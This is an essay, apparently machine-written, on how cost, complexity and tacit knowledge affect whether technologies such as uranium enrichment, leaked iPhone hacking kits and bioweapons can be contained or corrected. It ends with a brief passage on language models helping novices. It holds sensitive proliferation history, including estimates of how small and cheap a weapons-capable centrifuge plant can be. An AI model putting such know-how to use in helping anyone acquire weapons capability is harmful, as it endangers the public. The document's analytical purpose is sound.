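# How governable a technology is: cost, complexity and difficulty of replication

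## What makes a technology governable

Technologies differ in how far anyone can control them. Some, such as uranium enrichment plants, stay for decades with a few governments and large firms, under licence and inspection. Others, such as malicious software, pass from user to user within months, and nobody can recall them.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, until the uranium can fuel a reactor or, at far higher levels, a bomb. The French company Orano wants to build one, called Project Ike, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. *NRC to conduct environmental review of Orano's Project Ike enrichment facility* (Nuclear News, 2026) puts its floor area at 750,000 square feet and its cost at $5 billion, towards which the US Department of Energy has awarded $900 million. Orano applied for a licence in March 2026. The federal regulator, the Nuclear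 Regulatory Commission, aims to finish its review in April 2027 and has invited the public to say what the environmental study should examine (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *NRC accepted Orano's license application for the Project Ike enrichment facility*, 2026). *Orano submits environmental report for Project IKE* (World Nuclear News) gives 2031 as the start of production, by which time the plans will have been public for about five years.

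Coruna is a toolkit for breaking into iPhones. During 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found it first with a customer of a surveillance vendor, then with a suspected Russian espionage group that used it against Ukrainians, and then with a profit-seeking group operating from China. The researchers could not tell how it had changed hands. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) cites Rocky Cole, cofounder of the security firm iVerify, who estimates that Coruna took millions of dollars to develop and thinks it very likely began as a US government tool. A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, leaked onto the open internet a week after its discovery, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026).

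These cases differ in governability, which is how far laws, agreements, institutions or a technology's own design can control its spread, use and direction. The word predates its use for technology. Sjöblom and Andersson, in *Governance Mechanisms as Promoters of Governability*, trace it to a 1970s argument that modern democracies had taken on too many public tasks to be governable. Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive governance and governability*, later made it a tool for studying fisheries. They argue that governability depends on the thing governed, those who govern it, and the interactions between them, so it can vary by place and over time. In their view, people too often treat it as a quality of the governors alone. Tropical coastal waters, for example, have more species and more complex relations among them than temperate waters, which makes them harder to manage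 whoever is in charge. Technologies also differ in how hard they are to govern, so their physical and economic features deserve study before anyone drafts a treaty.

Governing a technology involves both containment, which means keeping it from actors who should not have it, and correction, which means changing, limiting or stopping it once its owners have it. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. Orano's predecessor, Areva, announced an earlier American enrichment plant, Eagle Rock, in 2008 and suspended the project in 2011, before the plant was built. Stopping Project Ike in 2035, with $5 billion spent and power companies relying on its fuel, would be much harder, even if containment had succeeded. With Coruna, containment has failed, and there is no obvious way to correct it because every holder has a separate copy. The remaining option is defence. According to Schneier on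 Security, for example, phones are safe from DarkSword if their owners install updates regularly.

### Cost, complexity and difficulty of replication

When people say that a technology is hard to get, they may mean that it is expensive, that it is complicated, or that outsiders cannot work out how to make it. All three are often true of nuclear technology, which is probably why people don't distinguish between them, but other technologies can have one of these properties without the others.

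The cost of a technology can be divided into four kinds. First development cost is what the original makers spent, including on dead ends. Entry cost is what a newcomer must spend to reach a given capability, and it is often lower than first development cost because the newcomer knows that the technology can work. Copying cost is what it takes to duplicate a finished product. Operating cost is what the holder pays to keep it useful. An estimate of entry cost is of little use unless it specifies the capability. For example, a government that wanted a few nuclear weapons would need much less than a commercial plant that supplies fuel to power stations.

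Orano's Project Ike will cost $5 billion even though Orano has little to invent. The plant will use centrifuges from an established manufacturer, ETC, and the regulator can speed up its review partly because the design resembles Eagle Rock, which it had already approved. Coruna, by contrast, cost millions to develop but almost nothing to copy. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a February 2026 criminal case in which one senior employee stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, costing the employer $35 million. Nobody could steal an enrichment plant that way. However, the contracts also provided for regular payments for follow-on support, so the buyer still expected to need help running the tools, even with perfect copies.

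Complexity can lie in the device or in the organisation that makes it. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, treats the two as separate obstacles. With a complex device, mistakes are easy to make and hard to diagnose. A complex organisation, such as a nuclear weapons programme with its many sites, suppliers and routines, is hard to rearrange around anything new. An expensive technology is not necessarily complex in either way. A large irrigation scheme, for example, can cost billions but present few technical difficulties to a competent engineer.

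Replication means building a working equivalent without the original makers, and its difficulty depends heavily on the kind of knowledge required. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and hand over, such as blueprints, instructions or code. Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice that nobody can fully write down, such as riding a bicycle, one of Montgomery's examples.

The best-known test of the difference is the case of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment consortium Urenco, used them in Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery disputes the usual account that the theft sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, and that the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and missing the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances.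 He cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Some of that gap must come from the harder design rather than from missing tacit knowledge. The lack of know-how caused a useful delay, but it did not stop Pakistan from completing the centrifuge.

Difficulty of replication protects very little where copying is easy. The later users of Coruna did not need the skill to write it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, makes the same point about AI when it notes that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model) can copy them instantly. People can also learn from copies. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups have now acquired advanced techniques they can adapt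 to newly found weaknesses, so the leak spread some of the skill as well as the product.

### Dual use and chokepoints

A dual-use technology has both civilian applications and harmful or military ones. Definitions differ in their focus, as Harris, Acton and Lin show in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission focuses on items, namely goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. A 2004 report on biology from the US National Academy of Sciences focuses on users, who may apply the same technique to human betterment or to bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that causes harm by accident. Officials can apply the first definition by checking shipments against a list of goods, but the other two require someone to monitor people and experiments.

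A chokepoint is an input or step that everyone needs and few can supply. Advanced AI chips are the current example. A small number of factories make virtually all of them, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that this concentration makes new production fairly easy to track, but that chips already sold are much harder to track. Malicious software has no comparable chokepoint, and Harris argues in *Concluding Observations* that this makes controls on its development nearly impossible.

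### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a technology controlled by a few willing actors may escape correction, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can change a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the economy has adapted to the technology, and changing it is expensive and slow. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." The essay treats the dilemma as closely related to the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology moves faster than law.

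When a technology is young, regulators have too little information about it. It is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and adjusted their habits to it. By then regulators have too little power to change course, because firms, customers and officials have an interest in carrying on.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, contends that the record since 1980 refutes the strongest reading of this argument, under which all control of technology would be futile. One reason is that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. A factory can run on a new process and still emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for a century. Regulation of such harms does come, though it tends to come late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone had to clean them up.

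The article's other main reason concerns nuclear power and aviation, where engineers cannot calculate every path to disaster. The danger is confined to relatively few facilities, competent organisations run them, and designers can add many layers of protection. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example of the dilemma, whereas the article counts it as a success because of its record on deaths. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a low death toll shows that owners can run reactors safely, while Collingridge also wanted to know how difficult and expensive it would be for a society to give them up.

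The article acknowledges that control has been less successful for risks with newly discovered causes, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and risks from diffuse, ill-defined capabilities. AI arguably poses both these risks and the kinds that have been easier to control. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, uses the dilemma to frame the question of when to act, but notes that AI, unlike space travel, mostly speeds up activities that existing jurisdictions already cover.

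*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not intend the dilemma as a reason to give up on control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that many people cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work, most of which is about keeping options open and choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply. They also criticise Collingridge for wanting those affected by a technology to have a say in it without explaining how to identify them or how they would prevail against richer and better organised interests. Official bodies have since worked on the early half of the problem. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, for example, is meant to help governments anticipate problems. But better foresight does not help them control a technology that the economy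 already depends on.

### Governing and governance

*Governance as theory* (2018) describes government as the formal state institutions that hold a monopoly of legitimate coercion and can make and enforce decisions. Harris and colleagues quote the political scientist Mark Bevir, who uses "governance" more broadly to cover all processes of governing, whether a government, a market or a network carries them out, and whether they work through laws, norms, power or language.

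The licence for Project Ike is governing in the narrow sense. The response to the iPhone kits was mostly governance. Researchers at a private company traced Coruna from user to user, and an ordinary owner's main protection is a software update from the manufacturer. States also played a part, but the contractor's manager was prosecuted only after the stolen components had reached the broker. Others may therefore still have some control over a technology that no state can govern, but with authority spread so widely, there may be nobody who can order a halt.

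### Does what keeps a technology scarce also make it hard to correct?

High cost and complexity limit who can have a technology, but any judgement of its governability depends on whether they also make it harder for its owners to correct. Most people who compare technologies assume that high barriers help. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that nuclear weapons took billions of dollars and years of work, so few countries had them and those few could coordinate, whereas AI's barriers are low and falling. This is persuasive as an argument about containment, but it is less clear that it applies to correction. An owner who has sunk billions into a technology has a strong reason not to stop. Montgomery notes that a weapons programme designed around one method of making nuclear material may struggle to switch to another, and Collingridge thought large, capital-intensive technologies the most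 expensive to correct. The safety record of reactors and airliners is evidence on the other side, because having few operators made rules easier to apply.

An assessor first works out what a newcomer would have to build and pay for, how much of the necessary skill cannot be written down, and whether outsiders can see the activity and withhold its inputs. The assessor combines these answers into a rating, then asks whether the owners can still correct or stop the technology and what changes would make it manageable. The last step is to ask whether a feared outcome is merely possible or would follow from every course of action still open. Candidates for the full procedure include frontier AI and stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere.

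## Working out what a newcomer would have to build and pay for

An estimate of entry cost starts with a list of what the newcomer has to do, which includes more than getting hold of the plans or the machine. Montgomery splits the spread of a technology into four stages, which he calls diffusion, adoption, integration and stabilisation. He argues that a newcomer can get through one stage and still fail at the next.

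During diffusion, new users gain access to the technology, usually as devices or written instructions. Other governments can obstruct this with export controls, better computer security or sabotage. During adoption, the users put the technology into production, and the barriers are mostly domestic. The users may lack tacit knowledge, suitable factories or enough engineers. Montgomery adds "absorption capacity", meaning the money, organisational maturity and ability to experiment that an institution needs to use somebody else's invention.

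Integration means rearranging existing systems around the new technology. Armed forces often resist this, and some governments are bad at it. Montgomery notes that regimes built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Stabilisation is the response from rival states and international bodies, which try to contain or reverse the spread, for example through arms control. As a result, a technology can reach a country and still change very little.

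A list of prices covers only part of what a newcomer needs. Money can buy machines, buildings and, up to a point, engineers, but Libya, one of Khan's customers, still did not get a working enrichment programme. Someone who obtains software such as Coruna has little left to do, while a country that obtains centrifuge drawings still has most of the work ahead of it.

### Why the first developer's bill misleads

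The easiest cost figure to find for a technology is usually what its first developer paid. In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, codenamed K-25, at an estimated cost of $100 million. It used gaseous diffusion, which separates the two isotopes of uranium by passing a gas through porous barriers thousands of times. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* gives the final cost as $500 million and describes a U of 54 adjoining four-storey buildings, almost half a mile long.

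Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, uses the K-25 plant to illustrate the old view of what uranium enrichment required. He writes that the plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, enclosed 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Milan (2025) reproduces this passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The Department of Energy puts the plant's area at some 60 acres, which probably includes the open ground between the wings of the U-shaped building.

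Much of the $500 million was spent finding out what would work. Builders broke ground in 1943, before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier, and the problem was still not fully solved in late 1944. They began with the power station, partly because they could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority if diffusion failed. Some suppliers had to build new factories. The bomb project was also paying for other methods, including an early centrifuge, which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, abandoned because the machines kept breaking down. A newcomer, who knows which methods are worth trying, can skip most of this.

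Newcomers can also buy better tools than earlier programmes had. Most of the centrifuge programmes Kemp studied date from the 1960s and 1970s. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), he points out that a newcomer today would have more modern machine tools, desktop computers and far more published research. New tools do not always lower the cost, however. Montgomery doubts some writers' prediction that 3D printing will put nuclear weapons within almost anyone's reach, because although the design files may spread easily, the printers need skilled operators and special materials, some of which governments already control. He finds no evidence so far that printing has increased the risk.

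A third saving can come from building a smaller plant. The United States built K-25 for a wartime weapons programme and used it until 1964, but a newcomer may want only a few bombs. Whether that makes the project cheaper depends on the enrichment method. A large diffusion plant produced far more for each dollar than a small one. According to *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, this kept countries without nuclear weapons from even considering enrichment. Centrifuges later allowed them to build much smaller plants that were commercially competitive and used a fraction of the electricity.

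### The plant in a school cafeteria

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope separates from the lighter one. In a passage that Milan quotes, Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He estimates that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

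Consumer prices rose about thirteenfold between 1945 and 2014, so K-25 cost roughly $6.5 billion in 2014 dollars, more than 300 times Kemp's figure. That ratio exaggerates the technical progress, because much of the saving comes from producing much less. Centrifuges made small plants practical, but Project Ike, a centrifuge plant, will still cost billions because it is meant to supply power stations.

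The $20 million is also a rough figure. In his chapter for Sokolski, Kemp estimates a related one by taking the price at which a German firm offered a basic centrifuge in 1959 and adjusting it for inflation. He concludes that the machines for a weapons-sized plant might cost less than $10 million in 2012 money. This assumes that the firm's price reflected its costs. He adds that the building, piping and control systems might cost more than the machines. These figures exclude the research beforehand, the uranium and the work of turning it into a weapon. But even if the plant cost five times the $20 million estimate, most governments could afford the $100 million.

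### Twenty countries and their centrifuges

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former science adviser to the US State Department, based his conclusions on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He says in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the research included conversations with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

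According to his chapter for Sokolski, 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines of a kind that export restrictions do not effectively control. Without foreign assistance, 14 developed them to a level suitable for making weapons. Other accounts of the research differ slightly. Kemp speaks of 21 programmes in the interview, and Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 countries that managed without outside help.

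Where Kemp could establish the dates, countries took an average of 25 months to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production, and most took between one and three years. The American and British teams of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff and needed about 15 months. Australia's independent programme was the slowest and took almost six years, but it began with three people and never employed more than six.

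The fourteen countries counted as working "without foreign assistance" had no foreign engineers to help them, but most did have a published description of a working centrifuge. The basic design came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped to perfect it by 1953. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia under an American government contract. The government published his reports between 1958 and 1960, and Kemp finds that almost all of the programmes that followed based their research on them. The United States then persuaded its allies to classify their centrifuge work, but by then the reports had already circulated around the world.

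Another reason for caution is that Kemp chose countries that had acquired centrifuges, so we cannot tell from his sample how many others tried and gave up. It is also hard to say when a programme began. He dates Sweden's to 1971, but the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority traces it to informal work that began in 1960 and grew over the following years. Sweden's programme would look much slower if measured from 1960.

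More importantly, the 25 months end when the machine is ready for mass production. The newcomer must then make large numbers of centrifuges and run them together as a plant. Kemp thinks this takes more effort than the research but is technically easier, and that unskilled workers can do most of it. The British, for example, hired milkmen to make parts for their first pilot plant.

### An early attempt to measure entry cost

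In 1960 the contractor Union Carbide estimated how long the whole job would take, in a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme. The National Security Archive (2012) has published the declassified results. Union Carbide expected a highly industrial country such as Sweden to need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. A country with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, would need about six and a half years. A non-industrial country, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from an industrial country.

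The Commission then paid Union Carbide to attempt the work itself. It wanted to know whether the method was economical and how easily other countries could use it to get weapons, not to have a pilot plant built. Union Carbide's team was the American team of 15 in Kemp's study. Within 15 months it had a group of centrifuges working together, which nobody was known to have achieved when Union Carbide wrote its first report.

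Oddly, the estimates went up after this success. In 1964 Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country would need eight years if it worked alone, or five if it had some technical knowledge of the American work. A country with limited industry would need about nine years alone, or seven with that knowledge. By these estimates, knowing about the American work would save two or three years. The company still thought that non-industrial countries could not develop centrifuges on their own.

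Both exercises are good models for an assessor. Sorting newcomers by what they already have is more informative than a single price, because the same plant is a much bigger undertaking for Egypt than for Sweden. A small team that starts with only what a newcomer would have can show more about the cost of entry than the first developer's accounts. This test is clearly unwise, though, where the result would be dangerous to publish.

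### What export controls can still do

Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier to centrifuge programmes but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. In his chapter he gives a later date, writing that by the end of the 1990s nearly any country, including developing ones, could get the technology and information it needed. In a passage quoted by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he explains that the technology required for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while countries have become steadily more capable. He wants governments to put more of their effort into addressing the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a desire for status.

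Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of ways to make bomb material without centrifuges. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes from the study that controls make the work harder because they force a country to develop the machines itself and spend time solving the problems that arise. Controls are also more effective against a badly run programme. Kemp told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own political and bureaucratic weaknesses, which technology barriers can make worse.

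Montgomery is more optimistic. He calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation, because the countries that bought from Khan struggled with a poor design and exposed themselves to foreign intelligence agencies. He and Kemp disagree less than they appear to, since Montgomery's evidence comes from these buyers, while most of Kemp's comes from countries that built simple machines for themselves. If governments close down the black market, future programmes may also build their own, and Kemp warns that they would then be harder to discover and more likely to succeed.

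### How quickly a falling cost lets newcomers in

When entry cost falls at a steady rate, it is easy to calculate when a given group of newcomers will be able to afford the technology. If reaching some capability costs $10 billion today and the cost falls by 20% a year, it will cost $10 billion × 0.8ⁿ after *n* years. The number of years until the cost reaches $100 million, a hundredth of the original, is log(100) / log(1/0.8), or about 21. If the cost halves every year instead, it takes less than seven years.

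| Annual fall in cost | Years until $1 billion | Years until $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 43.7 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The date when the cost reaches $100 million depends much more on how fast the cost falls than on the starting estimate. If the cost today were $20 billion, twice the estimate, and fell by 20% a year, that date would be only about three years later. If the original estimate were right but the cost fell by 10% a year, it would take an extra 23 years. An assessor with limited time should therefore spend most of it on estimating the rate of decline, even though the starting cost is usually easier to research.

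The cost may not fall at a steady rate. The drop from $6.5 billion for K-25 to $20 million for Kemp's small plant averages about 8% a year over 69 years, but most of it came by the 1960s, when centrifuges replaced diffusion. Someone who projected the cost of diffusion plants forward from 1950 would have missed that change. Officials who looked at the new method did better. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, one of them told the State Department that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. An assessor should also ask how many countries have the skills to develop any rival method now in the laboratory, such as laser enrichment.

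Even with the right rate, the sum shows only who could afford the technology. It assumes that money can buy the necessary skill, which was not true for Libya. It also leaves out motive, and a forecast based on cost alone would have predicted many more nuclear powers than exist. Sweden wanted centrifuges to make its own reactor fuel by about 1980, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority found no sign that anyone intended to make weapons material with them. The economic case for the project disappeared in the early 1970s. Montgomery lists Sweden, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, in his view largely because they had no clear reason to. Kemp likewise told MIT News that most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not built them.

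The risk of detection can also matter more than the price of the equipment. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 after discovering it through Syria's dealings with North Korea, and Kemp notes that the programme never recovered because Syria could not rebuild the reactor by itself. Small centrifuge plants are much harder to find than reactors, but a government considering one still has to weigh the risk of years of sanctions or an air strike, as well as the $20 million cost.

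## Finding out how much skill cannot be written down

The cyclotron was an early machine for smashing atoms. In the 1930s, its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Even Merle Tuve, one of the leading experimenters of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his cyclotron would work.

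One way to find out how much of a skill is tacit, as the cyclotron suggests, is to give the instructions to capable people who have had no contact with the original makers and see how far they get. If they succeed quickly, most of the knowledge was explicit. If they have to hire someone who has done it before, or repeat much of the original work, the instructions left out much of what mattered. Many such trials have happened by accident, some involving whole countries, but they are hard to compare because money, motive and talent differ from case to case. Deliberate experiments control these differences better but usually cover only part of the job.

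### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that designing a weapon also takes skills that exist only in people. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later government would inherit their papers but not their skill, and making a weapon would be closer to inventing it again than to copying it. In *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the argument, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

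Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. According to MacKenzie, the idea of the bomb was essentially in place by early 1943, and the physicists expected the rest to be straightforward. MacKenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

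The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but insisted these did not replace judgement. Dennis writes that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only 50 people at that level.

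Some of these designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but says the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to crude weapons.

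### Countries that tried to copy a bomb

The record of other countries is a better test, because some of them began with another country's design. The dates below are MacKenzie's.

| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff |
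| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

The Soviet bomb project came closest to testing whether written instructions are enough on their own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their scientists decided that copying it would be safer than using their own design. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the original. The project's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. By his account, his team still had to do all the calculations and experiments the Americans had done.

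Besides papers, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the bomb, but none of them had seen every part of the work. A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff at a British atomic research establishment covering both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, so their bomb was not a copy.

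Pakistan is a later example. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a weapon that had already worked in a test, but that the Pakistanis still took several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

These histories don't show how long the need to acquire tacit knowledge delays a programme. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually the larger job, so we cannot tell how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also had less money than the United States, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The documents did help, because Fuchs's information gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

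### Livermore's failed tests

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. Staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had produced. Yet the laboratory's first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

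Dennis treats Livermore's failures as an excellent example of how hard the work is even for well-trained people with full access to classified information. They are weaker evidence than they look, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and used new designs and materials. The failures show that reading about one weapon did not equip people to design a different one. The staff might still have succeeded if they had followed the instructions.

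However, MacKenzie concedes that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked. Most of those teams had little or no contact with experienced designers, so they developed whatever tacit knowledge they needed on their own before the first test.

He gives three further reasons not to exaggerate the case for uninvention. People who know a task is possible will try harder and waste less effort. Some of the skill is available elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry. And a government or group that wanted only a crude weapon might find a simpler route than the large programmes took. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries that followed the United States completed it faster than the United States had. A technology can therefore be hard to replicate at one stage and easier at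 the next, so an assessor should test each stage separately.

With these qualifications, the argument is plausible as a claim about delay. The world is unlikely to forget that nuclear weapons work, but a country that had given them up would need time, staff and experiments to make them again, and other countries might notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes how a state could unmake its weapons complex through the erosion of tacit knowledge and changes to its materials, institutions and beliefs.

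Skill can also fade in a country that keeps its weapons. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Several interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to trust their computer models more during the pause, especially as senior colleagues left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many of the weapons. They could still build bombs, but they had become worse at recognising when their calculations were wrong.

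### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for the question of which country would get the bomb next. According to declassified documents quoted by Nautilus, it was meant to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Livermore chose three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew so little about the subject. They produced a design that the laboratory judged credible.

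This is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design offered little protection even then. Similarly, MacKenzie cites reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT drafted roughly feasible designs from open documents. But the three physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material, make any parts or put them together, which was the work that had required so many engineers at Los Alamos. They also had years of training in physics, some of it tacit, and they knew that a bomb was possible. The experiment therefore measured how hard it was for trained physicists to design a weapon on paper.

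Iraq later showed how far a design can be from a weapon. By 1991 its scientists had drawn up at least five designs, each better than the last, according to an American weapons designer who assessed them. The scientists had still not settled on one they could build.

Nobody knows whether a small group could skip most of this work if it got hold of nuclear material. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote an analysis that still considered this possible but put more emphasis on the range of experienced specialists the group would need. Nobody is known to have tried. The large programmes that failed were attempting more than a crude weapon, so an assessor should leave the question open.

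### Buying plans and machines

A newcomer can also try to buy what it lacks. Pakistan's centrifuge programme had already begun work on a fairly simple machine when A.Q. Khan brought home his stolen designs. According to Montgomery, the programme dropped that machine for Khan's more complicated one and had to change all its plans for enrichment. Pakistan's industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. His programme also competed with a Pakistani effort to make plutonium, and nobody supervised him closely.

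Khan then sold the technology on, and his customers were in a worse position. They received the same flawed plans, along with used and broken parts. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Iran recognised that the original centrifuge was poor but could not test its first machine of a new design until 2009. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons system that Khan apparently promised.

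Because the programmes used the same parts, foreign intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which was then intercepted. North Korea did better: it chose the best of Khan's designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that the network did not bring that test forward.

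Iraq tried to buy modern equipment instead of plans, and did not rely on Khan's centrifuges. MacKenzie describes a well-funded programme with a fairly large trained workforce, plenty of computing power and many purchases from Western companies. It began in the mid-1970s and still had no weapon in 1991. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 caused some of the delay, but MacKenzie quotes an assessment that the programme's main weakness was a "lack of skilled personnel". The Iraqis could buy machines that did some of the work, but they had to learn for themselves how to use them together.

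These cases qualify Kemp's view that technology is no longer a real barrier. It remains a barrier for a government that hopes to buy what it would otherwise have to learn. Dennis calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is useful mainly because it gives other countries time to act.

### Biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that biology is not easier for newcomers, even though it does not need anything as large as an enrichment plant. She finds that state programmes in Iraq and South Africa achieved little for the time and money they spent, and that materials and published science were not enough without experienced people and an organisation that let them learn from each other. Secrecy made this harder because it kept specialists apart. Even the Soviet Union, with its huge programme,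 had trouble moving production of an agent from one site to another. The new site had the documents, but it needed staff from the old one and several more years of work.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known terrorist case. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees, and it spent years trying to make biological weapons. Its attempts to use them in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, and the people it killed with a chemical agent died from sarin. Lack of skill only partly explains the biological failures, because the anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless strain. It is also risky to generalize from a single group, particularly one as erratic as Aum.

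### Giving novices a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions at any hour and suggest what went wrong with an experiment. If they can do the job of an experienced colleague, lack of skill will be a much weaker barrier to replicating a technology than it was. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 one of these models, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

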